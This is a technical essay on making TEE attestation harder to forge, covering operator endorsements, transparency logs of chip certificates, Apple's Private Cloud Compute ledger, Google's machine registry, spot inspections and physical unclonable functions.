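Three TEEs from different vendors usually run the same program, and a bug in that program exposes all of them. Signal's three clusters had this weakness because they shared one codebase. Dauterman and colleagues suggest writing the program more than once or proving it correct mathematically, but both are expensive. They also warn that a malicious developer could hide a backdoor in an update. For very sensitive systems, they suggest that the developer give up the ability to update the program, though this would also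 prevent bug fixes.

The verifier's software can also be a shared weakness. It needs separate code to read each vendor's reports, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that in existing verification software, a bug in the code for one vendor can compromise the checks for all the others. Adding a third vendor could therefore make the checks on the first two less reliable. The researchers run the code for each vendor in its own sandbox, which prevents a compromised component from impersonating other vendors' chips. The delay for an AMD report was under 3 milliseconds when the host helped with some of the cryptography.

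### Operator endorsements

If someone extracts a key at home, as in TEE.fail, a verifier can't tell reports signed with it from reports signed in a guarded data centre. An operator endorsement is meant to let the verifier tell them apart by adding the data-centre company's signature to the chipmaker's.

Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a file format for it. Every Intel machine's attestation evidence can carry a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), a string of 16 or 32 bytes. The operator, not Intel, signs a short statement linking one PIID to an owner's name, preferably an internet domain such as a cloud company's. When a quote arrives, the verifier checks the operator's signature and the dates, then compares the PIID in the statement with the one in the evidence.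 If they match exactly, the verifier passes the owner's name to the customer's software, which decides whether that owner is acceptable.

Requiring signatures from several independent parties works well against an attacker who physically extracts a key from their own server. No reputable operator has endorsed that server, so verifiers that require an endorsement will reject signatures made with the stolen key.

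It works less well against someone who holds Intel's keys, because the endorsement covers an identifier that isn't secret. A forger with Intel's intermediate CA key could generate a key pair on a laptop and certify it under the PIID of a machine in a real data centre. They could then attach the operator's genuine endorsement, and the identifiers would match. A thief with a copy of the endorsed machine's own key wouldn't need a new certificate. In both cases, the forger needs only an Intel key, so the chance remains *p* instead of falling to *p*^2.

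An endorsement that also covered the machine's public key would stop the laptop. The operator would have to sign again whenever a security update changed the key, but this might add little work, since Bronk and colleagues already recommend renewing endorsements when Intel issues such updates.

Endorsements are also hard to withdraw. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* presents a factory reset as a way to recover from a stolen key, because the machine gets a new PIID and the old endorsement no longer applies to it. But a thief who kept the old key can keep using the old PIID and endorsement. The format has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement, and Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default. Verifiers would have to rely on Intel revoking the machine's old certificate, or operators would have to choose much shorter lifetimes.

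As of December 2026, the Platform Ownership Endorsement is still a draft. Bronk and colleagues published the current revision in July, and it expires on 24 January 2027 unless they renew it. The draft refers to Intel software for creating and checking endorsements, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported earlier in the year that this software had not yet appeared. The paper also reported that Google was working on a link between Intel machines and Google's cloud, possibly for mid-2026, but perhaps in its own format. AMD had announced no equivalent.

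### Data-centre execution assurance

Data-centre execution assurance is a related proposal for proving that a TEE is running in a cloud company's protected building, using a second report from a physical or virtual TPM. The verifier checks that the TPM's report and the processor's report describe the same running machine. A forger with a stolen Intel key would also need a TPM key that the verifier associates with the data centre. Unlike a fixed endorsement, the TPM's report can include a new nonce each time, so a forger can't reuse an old report.

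Proof of Cloud, a group that has human witnesses inspect machines, has adopted this method for the second level of its scheme. Only the level that relies on witnesses was operating when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared.

Azure already allows something similar, since a verifier can require both the virtual TPM's signature and the processor's report. An outsider needs keys from both Microsoft and the chipmaker to forge the two. Microsoft itself needs much less, because the processor measures a layer of Microsoft's software, and that layer measures the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that the running program was built from it. A customer who distrusts Microsoft therefore still depends heavily on it for both signatures.

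AWS Nitro uses one signature to attest to both the measurement and the operator, so it adds no second key. At the time of the comparison in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google's confidential virtual machines had no operator endorsement. Anyone with an Intel TDX server could start Google's published firmware on it and produce a report with the same measurements as one from Google's data centre.

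### A GPU report inside a processor report

When an AI service uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, software on the processor usually checks the GPU, so a forger with an Intel key needs nothing from Nvidia, even though the service has certificates from both companies.

Asking customers to verify Nvidia's signature themselves doesn't fix this, because the forger can borrow a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere, as the TEE.fail researchers did.

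Someone with a forged Nvidia identity could also connect a fake GPU to an honest Intel machine, whose software would accept it and send it the customer's data. Either company's failure can therefore expose the data. If each has a 5 per cent risk of failure, the total risk is 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10 per cent. If both had to fail before the data was exposed, the risk would be 0.25 per cent.

Nvidia could prevent the borrowing by having the GPU sign the processor's key along with the session's nonce, and work only with that processor. The GPU's signature could also make a false result harder to pass off. But a fake processor could still read a customer's messages on its own, because it receives and decrypts them before any GPU is involved.

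### What the vendors have in common

The value of *c* depends on which failures could affect several vendors at once, and the vendors share more than is apparent from their separate certificates.

TSMC makes AMD's and Nvidia's main server chips in Taiwan, while Intel makes most of its server processors itself but uses TSMC for some products. A corrupt TSMC employee could reach both AMD's and Nvidia's designs, including any keys wired into the circuits, but not their CA keys, which the companies keep elsewhere. Requiring signatures from both AMD and Nvidia therefore gives less protection against an attack at TSMC than against a break-in at one company's headquarters.

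Signal's three clouds are another example. AWS signs Nitro attestations with its own key, so a theft of Intel's attestation keys would have affected only the cluster on Azure. But the AWS machines in Signal's tests also contained Intel processors, so a backdoor in those processors might have exposed two of the three clusters.

Vendors also copy or share designs. Intel and AMD chose similar memory encryption, so DDRop could attack both companies' processors with the same kind of interposer. AMD, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft developed Caliptra together. If many chips use it, more engineers will examine the design, but a mistake they miss could appear in the boot ROM of all those chips, where nobody can correct it.

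The largest weakness that independent signers share may currently be their mathematics. AMD, Nvidia and AWS all rely on the P-384 curve, so someone who broke it could forge reports from all three. The discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December make this risk harder to dismiss, even though the companies didn't name the algorithms. A verifier that wants several signatures would be safer requiring at least one based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA.

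Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American, so the US government has legal authority over all of them. For criminals, 1 per cent may be a reasonable guess for *c*, because breaking into Intel doesn't help them break into AMD. A customer who fears the US government should use a much higher figure. If there were an even chance that it could compel every vendor to cooperate, the risk would be about 50 per cent whether the customer required three signatures or thirty.

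If machines in several countries each hold the whole secret, an order in any one of those countries would expose it. Splitting the secret between them forces a government to obtain shares abroad. But if American companies made all the chips, the US government might still be able to get false attestation reports for machines in any country. Only an attestation root that belongs to a company outside the US government's reach would change that, and few such companies make server processors.

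## Making forged attestations detectable

A government that can compel every chipmaker can collect as many signatures as a verifier demands. Engineers can still make forgery riskier by ensuring that every false certificate leaves public evidence. They usually do this with a transparency log, a public append-only record whose keeper cannot alter or hide entries without being detected. Browser makers adopted such logs for web certificates partly because of the DigiNotar breach, and chipmakers could log chip certificates in the same way.

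### How a transparency log works

A Merkle tree lets readers check a log for changes quickly, without downloading the whole log and comparing it with an older copy, as they would have to with a plain list. The log's keeper hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, changes if any entry changes.

Suppose a log contains eight certificates, A to H, and a simple rule replaces the hash function: square the left number, add three times the right number, divide by 101 and keep the remainder.

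| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | A 12, B 45, C 7, D 89, E 31, F 60, G 93, H 24 |
| Pairs | AB 77, CD 13, EF 30, GH 35 |
| Fours | ABCD 9, EFGH 96 |
| Root | 66 |

For AB, the calculation is 12² + 3 × 45 = 279, which leaves 77. At regular intervals the keeper signs a tree head, a short statement giving the root, the number of entries and the time.

To prove that certificate F is in the log, the keeper supplies three numbers: 31 for E, 35 for GH and 9 for ABCD. The person checking hashes F to get 60 and works upwards:

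31² + 3 × 60 = 1,141, which leaves 30

30² + 3 × 35 = 1,005, which leaves 96

9² + 3 × 96 = 369, which leaves 66

The result matches the signed root. A different certificate with a hash of 61 would have given 27 instead. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the keeper signed an earlier tree head when the log contained only A to F. Its root was 9² + 3 × 30 = 171, which leaves 70. The keeper now supplies 9, 30 and 35. Anyone who saved the old tree head can recalculate the old root from 9 and 30, and calculate the new root from all three numbers. If the keeper had replaced B since then, the hash for ABCD would have changed, and with a proper hash function the keeper could not find numbers that produced both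 roots.

In 2021, a single wrong bit in an entry of Yeti 2022, a web certificate log run by DigiCert, made the entry inconsistent with a tree head that DigiCert had already signed. Nobody suspected tampering, but DigiCert could not repair the tree and had to retire the log.

### Witnesses

A dishonest keeper could maintain two trees and show the victim the one with a forged certificate and everyone else the one without it. Each tree would have valid proofs, so the victim would discover the trick only by comparing tree heads with other people.

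Witnesses are independent organisations that make this comparison for everyone. Each keeps a record of the last tree head it signed, and signs the next only after checking a consistency proof between the two. A verifier accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If there are *n* witnesses and verifiers require *k* signatures, a keeper who wants both trees accepted needs at least this many witnesses to sign both:

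dishonest witnesses = 2*k* − *n*

If there are seven witnesses and verifiers require five signatures, the keeper could deceive the victim only if at least three witnesses cheated by signing both trees. If verifiers required only three signatures, the keeper could show one tree to three witnesses and the other to three different witnesses, and none of them would have to cheat.

Witnesses' signatures show that everyone is seeing the same list. Witnesses don't check whether the entries are genuine, so the list may still contain false certificates. Monitors read the entries and look for any that shouldn't exist.

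### What web logs have caught

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, the web's system for logging certificates, and published its specification in 2013. A CA submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it, normally within 24 hours. Chrome has rejected new certificates without such promises since 2018. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

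In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a CA owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it during a test. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google soon found more in the logs, and Symantec eventually raised its count to 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found another batch in the logs. The investigation that followed covered at least 30,000 certificates, and in 2018 Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old roots.

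Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities in the world, and its audits had not revealed the problem. It had no apparent intention to spy on anyone, so the case is better evidence that logs expose carelessness than that they expose espionage. But Google could find the certificates without Symantec's help, and Symantec could not deny its own signatures.

### Logging every chip certificate

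For chips, the vendor would submit each device certificate to a log. The operator would store the inclusion proof and a witnessed tree head alongside the certificate, then send all three with every attestation report. A verifier would reject any chip whose certificate lacked a valid proof. It could check the proof without contacting the log, so the log's keeper wouldn't learn which chips people were using.

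AMD would need to adapt the format, because its service creates a new certificate for each request. The log could instead record the chip's identifier, firmware versions and public key, which stay the same across requests.

A forger who has AMD's intermediate key could use a laptop to invent a chip that doesn't exist. But no verifier will accept it until the forger has put it in the log, where anyone can find it years later. Monitors could then look for three kinds of evidence of forgery.

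An AMD chip derives exactly one attestation key for each combination of firmware versions, so if two entries had the same chip identifier and versions but different keys, at least one would be false. A forger might certify a laptop's key under a real machine's identity, for example to reuse the operator's endorsement of that machine. This would create such a mismatch, which anyone could find without AMD's help.

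If the forger invents a new identifier, the certificate won't match any real chip. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the log with factory records and buyers' inventories, so the vendor needs to keep good records. For its consumer devices, Apple collects the public key that each chip generates during manufacturing, and its servers later attest only to devices found in those records. An auditor with a similar list from a server chipmaker's factory could check every entry in the log.

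Comparing the number of chip identities in the log with the number of chips made can reveal forgeries. If a factory packaged 1,000,000 chips and the log contains 1,000,400 identities, at least 400 are false. Scrapped chips can make smaller numbers of forgeries hard to detect. If the factory scrapped 1 per cent of its chips after certifying them, the log would contain 10,000 entries for chips that no longer exist, so the vendor should also log each scrapped chip. The total number of chips must come from someone other than the vendor, such as the foundry or the packaging company, because the vendor could adjust its own count to match the log.

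A log would also make it easier to recover from the theft of a CA key. The thief could backdate a certificate, but couldn't insert an entry into a tree that witnesses had already signed. Verifiers could reject chips logged after the theft until the vendor had a new key and still accept those logged earlier, so millions of genuine machines would keep working.

### Copied keys leave no new entry

Monitors wouldn't notice a forger who had copied a real chip's key through TEE.fail, BadFuse or the theft of a vendor's database, because the forger would use that chip's genuine certificate, which is already in the log. The log also wouldn't expose a genuine chip running malicious firmware, or someone who had the seed behind a cloud company's shared VLEK.

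A certificate log is much less useful against Intel and AMD themselves, because Intel can calculate the keys of its single-processor servers and AMD can probably do the same for its chips. If either company had to log its certificates, a government could demand a real chip's key instead of a false certificate and leave no trace. A log would do much more to restrain a vendor that had kept no chip secrets, because that vendor could forge only by issuing new certificates.

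### Logs of software and logs of hardware

Most transparency logs in private AI services record software. Apple announced the servers behind its AI features in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) and promised a public log with measurements of all the code they run. It said it would publish the software within 90 days of logging it, and that users' devices would refuse to send data to a server running unlogged software. Meta has a similar log at Cloudflare for WhatsApp. NCC Group (2025) reviewed a log of software binaries in Private AI Compute, Google's equivalent service.

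As Gloria Z notes, publishing software releases in a log helps prevent a company from giving one targeted user a version with a backdoor. But the log does not protect against a stolen chip key, because the forger can copy the measurement of a logged release into the false report.

Hardware records are rarer, and most are kept by companies that operate machines. Meta logs the certificates of chips in its WhatsApp service. Apple has a ledger of hardware, Google has a registry of its Intel machines, and the Proof of Cloud alliance is building a registry for several companies. Intel, AMD and Nvidia have not announced public logs of all the chips they certify, so nobody outside these companies can do the count described above.

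An operator's log of its chips is still useful. If Meta's app accepts only chips that Meta has logged, someone with AMD's key also has to get a fake chip into the log or impersonate one that is already there. But the log covers only one company's service, and the operator may be the party that users want to check.

### How Apple records its hardware

Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on servers with its own chips. On those servers, Apple is the chip designer, the certificate authority and the operator, so no separate chipmaker acts as a check on it. Apple relies instead on a strict procedure for issuing certificates, which it describes in its 2024 announcement.

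At the factory, staff list each server's components and photograph them at high resolution, then seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using independent sources of data, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple certifies the server's key only after these checks. The key derives from a secret in the chip's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. A user's device refuses to send data to a server without a valid certificate.

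This should make it difficult for a supplier or a single Apple employee to introduce a fake server. But the public has to trust the observer's work, because the public log in the 2024 design covers software measurements, not server certificates. If Apple certified a key outside the normal procedure, researchers could not detect it from that log.

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced it was extending the service to Google's data centres, on machines with Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. It also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer.

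This is the closest any large AI service has come to combining a hardware log with several independent signatures, but the announcement doesn't say who can read the ledger, whether outside witnesses sign it, or whether users' devices check it. If only Apple can read it, the ledger could help Apple notice a machine substituted at Google, but it wouldn't help users catch Apple doing the same.

Apple could fix much of this by publishing the ledger, with identifiers disguised if necessary, and inviting outside witnesses. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, objects instead that, without a reproducible build, outsiders can't confirm that Apple's published source code produced the running software. This matters less for detecting forged hardware, and Apple does publish the binaries for inspection.

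Apple also tries to stop attackers from targeting specific users. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address, and carry a credential that doesn't identify the user. Apple's load balancer then picks a small group of servers without access to the user's identity, and the device encrypts the request for those servers alone. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Apple's Ivan Krstić argued at a conference in June that attackers should have to compromise the whole fleet of servers to reach a specific person.

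This makes forgery easier to detect because the attacker needs many more fakes. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and a device encrypts each request for ten of them, chosen at random. An attacker with one fake server could read about one in 1,000 of a given person's requests. The attacker would need about 670 fakes for an even chance of reading that person's next request. That many unexplained servers would be hard to miss in a public log.

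### Google's registry and Proof of Cloud

Google now lets customers check whether an Intel TDX machine belongs to its cloud. Intel's certificate for each machine contains an identifier called the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a verifier extracts the PPID from the certificate and looks it up in a public registry. If the machine is Google's, the registry returns the machine's region and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. In the tutorial's example, the region is us-central1 (Iowa) and the date is 17 February 2026.

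The same tool checks that the quote contains a hash of the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance number. This prevents someone from passing off one customer's quote as another's.

Flashbots has added the registry check to its verification software because a single web request is enough to expose a server in someone's basement. Flashbots would prefer Intel's operator endorsements, which any hosting company could adopt. Google describes the registry as a lookup service and mentions no append-only log or witnesses, so customers have no evidence that Google has left the entries unchanged. A forger with Intel's intermediate key could also pass the check by putting a listed machine's identifier in a false certificate, and the operator endorsements have the same weakness.

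Proof of Cloud aims to do the same for many hosting companies. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) use the term for any cryptographic proof that the attesting hardware is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. The alliance of that name includes several blockchain and confidential computing companies. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced it when they responded to TEE.fail.

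In the first level of the alliance's scheme, people visit a data centre to confirm that a particular machine is there. zkVerify (2025), a member, says several members check and sign each entry so that no single group can change the registry. iExec, another member, writes in *Proof of Cloud* that the registry permanently links a hardware identifier to a physical location, and that the alliance is working on a browser extension that would show a tick for listed machines.

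The alliance has been slower to build the log. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported in the first half of 2026 that the website could check quotes, but that outsiders had no way to query the promised append-only registry. It also noted that visiting every processor doesn't scale. A planned third level would monitor machines continuously, because a single visit provides little evidence about who opens the server afterward.

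### One chip in two places

A copied key is easiest to detect when the original and the copy are both in use. If a registry lists a chip in Iowa and a verifier traces a report signed with that chip's key to Frankfurt, somebody has moved the chip, relayed its reports or copied its key.

Response times can show that a signature didn't come from a chip's claimed location. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and Iowa is about 7,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, so a round trip takes at least 75 milliseconds. If a verifier in Frankfurt sends a new nonce and receives the signed answer in 20 milliseconds, the key can't be in Iowa, where the chip is supposed to be. A careful forger would wait before answering, so this test mainly catches careless ones.

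A counter inside the chip would be harder to imitate. If the chip numbers its reports and a customer has just received number 500, then issuing number 480 would reveal a copy. A forger who guesses 600 will pass at first, but the real chip will eventually issue its own number 600, and the duplicate will reveal the forgery. TPMs already include a clock reading and a count of restarts in their signed statements, and monitors could use these in a similar way.

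All these methods require verifiers to share what they have seen. A forger who uses the copied key to deceive only one verifier can avoid detection if that verifier shares nothing with the others. The methods also fail when the chip's owner is the forger, because the owner can switch off the real chip while using the copied key.

### Physical spot checks

An inspector can select entries from a log at random, visit the data centres and ask to see the chips. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and the inspector checks *m* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

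chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

The term in brackets is the chance that one randomly chosen entry is genuine. If 1 per cent of entries are false and the inspector checks 300, the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the forger, whether the log contains 100,000 chips or ten million.

| False entries | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
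|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.001%, or ten in a million | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

Spot checks are therefore a good defence against a country or company that claims to have large numbers of chips that don't exist, but they are almost useless against a spy who needs only ten fake chips. They suit an auditor checking whether a data centre has the chips it declares.

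Witnesses should sign the tree head before anyone draws the sample for inspection, so that the owner can't remove suspicious entries afterwards. Inspectors then need to visit the sites quickly, or the owner could move the same chips from one site to the next. At each machine, the inspector sends a new nonce and checks the signature. The machine must be disconnected from the network during this check, or it could relay the nonce to a chip, or a copied key, somewhere else.

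A chip whose key someone has copied will usually pass the inspector's test, because the real chip is present and can sign. It would fail if the copying used the form of BadFuse that destroys the chip's seed. To detect other cases of copying, inspectors would have to examine the machine for signs of tampering, or use seals that show whether anyone has opened it since the last visit.

### When detection comes too late

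If a machine with a forged attestation receives a private message or the key to an AI model, discovering the forgery a month later doesn't make the information secret again. Detection protects these victims mainly by deterring forgery. A vendor under a secret order could still comply, but the false certificate would remain public, and a gag order on the vendor couldn't stop an outsider from finding it. The risk of discovery would worry a company that depends on foreign customers more than an intelligence agency that expects to deny everything.

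A waiting period could prevent some forged attestations from being accepted, instead of only exposing them afterward. Verifiers could refuse any chip that had been in the log for less than, say, two weeks, which would give monitors time to object. This delay would be a nuisance on the web, where people expect a new site to work immediately, but server chips usually spend weeks in packaging, shipping and installation anyway. The vendor would need to log each chip's permanent identity at the factory and apply the delay only to that entry, because waiting two weeks after every urgent firmware update would leave machines exposed.

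Late detection is more useful when the harm takes time. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre would need about 100 days to reach the treaty's threshold with 1 per cent of its GPUs. Inspectors who found invented chips in the first month could still stop the training.

### What a public log reveals

A log of every chip would show competitors how many processors a vendor makes and when. It could also reveal who owns them. Cloud customers see the identifiers of the chips that serve them, and by pooling them could estimate the size of the fleet. Anyone with a PPID can already use Google's registry to find out whether the machine is Google's and which region it is in. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would be particularly reluctant to have their chips listed.

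Vendors could hide the chip identifiers by logging a hash of each certificate combined with a random number. The chip's owner would receive the random number and pass it to verifiers, who could then find the right entry. Everyone else could count the entries but not read them. But monitors without confidential access to the identifiers could no longer see when one chip has two keys, which is the clearest evidence of forgery. Hiding who bought each chip is easier, because a certificate doesn't need to name the buyer.

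### Who is watching

A false certificate can sit in a public log for months if nobody checks the log. In October 2023 the operator of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service, discovered that someone had been intercepting its users' connections at two hosting companies in Germany. The interceptors had obtained valid certificates for the site, and the first had been in the public logs since April. The operator noticed only because the interceptors let one of the certificates expire. He suspected a lawful interception order, but nobody confirmed it.

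Even specialists can miss unauthorised certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 of them for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by Cloudflare. Cloudflare offers its customers alerts about new certificates, but it learned of these only in September 2025, after someone reported them on a public mailing list. It admitted that its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and said it had found no evidence of misuse.

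False certificates would be harder to catch for chips than for websites. Google has an obvious reason to look for false certificates for google.com, but a chip that doesn't exist has no owner to notice its certificate. Someone would have to compare the log with factory data, and the vendor, which has the best data, is the company that the log is supposed to check.

The foundry or test house could keep its own log, with an entry for each chip that passes testing on the wafer. Monitoring software could then flag any vendor certificate without a matching entry, so a forger would need help from both companies. Rival chipmakers, large cloud customers and foreign governments all have reasons to run that software, but the vendors would have to publish the data first.

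## Keys that the manufacturer never knew

A certificate log does little to restrain a vendor that can calculate the keys of chips it has already certified. One remedy is to ensure that the vendor never knows the chips' secrets. Gloria Z writes that key provenance requires trust unless engineers use something like a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a secret from random manufacturing variation instead of storing it.

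A vendor that obtains a real chip's private key can sign as that chip. Separately, the vendor can certify that a public key belongs to a genuine chip, whether or not the chip exists. A PUF can prevent the vendor from copying the private key, but the vendor can still certify a key pair generated on a laptop.

### How a PUF makes a key

A common type of PUF uses SRAM, the fast memory inside almost every processor. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1. Tiny differences between their transistors make most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern across thousands of cells is different in every chip, and nobody at the factory chooses it.

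Some cells are so evenly balanced that they settle differently from one power-up to the next. Typically 3 to 10 per cent of the bits differ from the first reading, and designers often allow for 15 per cent or more to cover heat, cold and ageing. One wrong bit would produce a completely different key, so the chip must correct the errors.

During enrolment, usually at the factory, the chip reads its cells, picks a random key, and calculates helper data that links the reading to the key. It stores only the helper data. Whenever it needs the key, it reads the cells again and uses the helper data to recover the key from the noisy reading.

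Suppose a chip uses five cells for each bit of the key, and one of those bits is 1:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Key bit, repeated five times | 11111 |
| First reading of the cells | 01101 |
| Helper data: 1 wherever the two rows above differ | 10010 |
| Later reading, with an error in the third cell | 01001 |
| 1 wherever the later reading and the helper data differ | 11011 |
| Majority | 1 |

After recovering every bit, the chip hashes the result, derives a key pair from it, and erases the private key when it has finished signing.

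Five cells per bit would not be enough in practice. If each cell has a 10 per cent chance of error, the majority vote gives the wrong bit 0.86 per cent of the time, and all 256 bits of a 256-bit key must be correct.

| Cells per key bit | Cells needed | Chance that the 256-bit key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 89% |
| 15 | 3,840 | 0.9% |
| 31 | 7,936 | About 1 in 570,000 |

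Even the last row needs only about a kilobyte of memory, and most designs use more efficient codes than simple repetition.

Helper data can be public if the cells are unbiased. An attacker who sees 10010 knows that the cells' first reading was either 01101 or 10010, but not which, so the key bit could still be 1 or 0. But if 60 per cent of the cells settle at 1, the first pattern is one and a half times as likely as the second, and the attacker can guess the bit correctly 60 per cent of the time. Designers therefore use extra cells or discard some of the biased data.

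### Attacks on PUFs

Modelling attacks work on PUFs that accept inputs, called challenges, from outside and return responses. In an arbiter PUF, two signals travel through a series of stages, and the challenge determines which path they take at each stage. The response is a single bit showing which signal arrived first. Each signal's total delay is the sum of its delays at each stage, so about 65 numbers describe a 64-stage circuit. In 2010 Rührmair and colleagues used roughly 2,500 responses from a simulated circuit to predict further responses with 99 per cent accuracy, after less than a second of computing. Designers responded by combining several arbiters, but researchers later broke many of those designs too, including one in commercial radio tags.

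These attacks don't work on a PUF that only generates a key, because its readings never leave the chip. Engineers call this a weak PUF because it has only one or a few responses. *Trustless TEE update. August 24*, a 2024 progress report on the Flashbots forum, favours weak PUFs in the short run.

A laboratory can attack weak PUFs by probing. In 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues recovered a chip's SRAM start-up pattern by recording the faint light its transistors emit while the SRAM is read. They then used a focused ion beam to make another chip of the same model produce the same pattern. "Unclonable" is an exaggeration, although the attack takes expensive equipment and must be repeated for every chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* now says only that probing "tends to destroy" the variations, after a reader objected to the words "physically impossible".

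PUFs still have an advantage over fuses because an attacker has to capture a PUF's secret while the chip is running. Fuses hold their secret even when the chip is off. Recon's *Extracting Antifuse Secrets from the DEF CON 32 badge (RP2350)* (2025), a conference talk summary, reports that researchers extracted data from antifuses, a type of fuse memory that many engineers consider highly secure.

Once the chip has recovered its key, though, the key can leak like any other. TEE.fail recorded a processor's memory traffic during signing, and a PUF would not have prevented that. Much of the design work therefore goes into error correction and signing circuits that don't reveal the key through electromagnetic radiation. *Autonomous Secure Remote Attestation* (van Dijk, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme meant to stay secure even if an attacker can observe everything the chip stores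 in digital form.

### Whether a PUF removes the need to trust the vendor

A vendor could learn a PUF's secret during enrolment, when the cells' values pass through ordinary circuits and a tester with debug access could record them. With that recording and the helper data, the vendor could calculate the key for as long as the chip was in use. Design And Reuse's *Secure-IC & Trasna are introducing a revolutionary PUF solution* warns that attackers could subvert enrolment. The warning is reasonable, though it comes from companies selling a PUF that doesn't need enrolment.

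A chip that fills its own fuses from an internal random number generator has the same weakness as a PUF, and gives the same protection if nobody reads out the secret. A PUF adds protection mainly against people who steal or dissect the chip later, and adds little against the vendor.

Nor can a buyer easily tell whether a chip contains a PUF at all. A dishonest designer could replace it with a short calculation:

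fake PUF secret = HMAC (designer's secret, chip's serial number)

The resulting keys would look random, differ from chip to chip and never change, but the designer could calculate all of them. No test of the chip's outputs would reveal the substitution.

Even if the PUF is genuine and the enrolment honest, the vendor can certify a key generated on a laptop as a PUF's output, so Gloria Z's exception for PUFs is too generous.

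Preventing the vendor from copying a chip's key is still worthwhile, because the vendor could then forge signatures only in ways that a transparency log can expose.

### Randomness from the owner

According to CHIPS Alliance, the owner of a new Caliptra chip can program up to 32 random bytes, called "field entropy", into reserved fuses. After a restart, the chip combines these bytes with its factory secret to derive a new key pair, its local identity. An attacker needs both the factory secret and the owner's random bytes to calculate the private key.

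The risk arises when the owner first receives the chip's new key. The chip uses its factory key to sign a certificate for the local identity, but someone who copied the factory secret could sign a similar certificate for a key stored on a laptop. CHIPS Alliance therefore says the owner can't rely on the factory key's signature alone. The owner could, for example, read the new public key over a cable while the machine is disconnected from every network. After recording that key, the owner should reject any other local identity for the chip, even one signed with the factory key.

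The fuses can be programmed only once, so a second-hand buyer may find none left to program. An attacker who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance while the chip is away for repair, can still calculate the key. The certificate for the local identity can't be revoked, so CHIPS Alliance suggests keeping a list of accepted certificates or revoking an authority above them.

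Field entropy also protects only verifiers who use the owner's record, so it does little for a cloud customer who distrusts the cloud company.

OpenTitan's owner identity similarly moves the power to certify, because the owner's CA can replace the creator's. OpenTitan also offers an alternative to the creator's CA, in which the chip signs its own certificate and verifiers look up its public key in a device registry. This makes it easier to revoke a single chip or issue it a new certificate after a firmware update. But OpenTitan says trusting the registry is no different from trusting the creator's CA, since anyone able to add entries could add false ones.

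A registry shared by several organisations could help buyers of second-hand chips. An update to the creator's firmware can invalidate a chip's original identity, and without such a registry the next buyer has to rely on a certificate supplied by the seller.

### Registering keys at delivery

Independent witnesses could take over part of the vendor's role when a machine arrives at the data centre. No chipmaker currently offers this as a complete service, but it might work as follows:

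1. The witnesses disconnect the machine from all networks.
2. The owner and the witnesses each add random bytes to the chip, and it derives a new identity key.
3. Each witness sends the chip a nonce and checks the signature against the new public key.
4. The witnesses sign a record of the public key, the chip's identifier and the date, then publish it in a transparency log.

A verifier that required this record would reject any fake chip invented later, even one certified with a stolen vendor CA key. The record has to contain the public key, because a forger could copy an identifier, as with Intel's operator endorsements.

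Adding new random bytes is also important because, if the witnesses registered the chip's factory key, a vendor with a copy of the factory secret could go on signing as that chip. Caliptra's separate fuse slots would let different parties contribute bytes, and the key would stay secret as long as at least one of them kept its bytes secret. CHIPS Alliance's main specification describes two 16-byte slots, while its provisioning guide lists four eight-byte slots. If an attacker knew everything except one eight-byte slot, about 2^64 possibilities would remain, which a determined government might be able to search.

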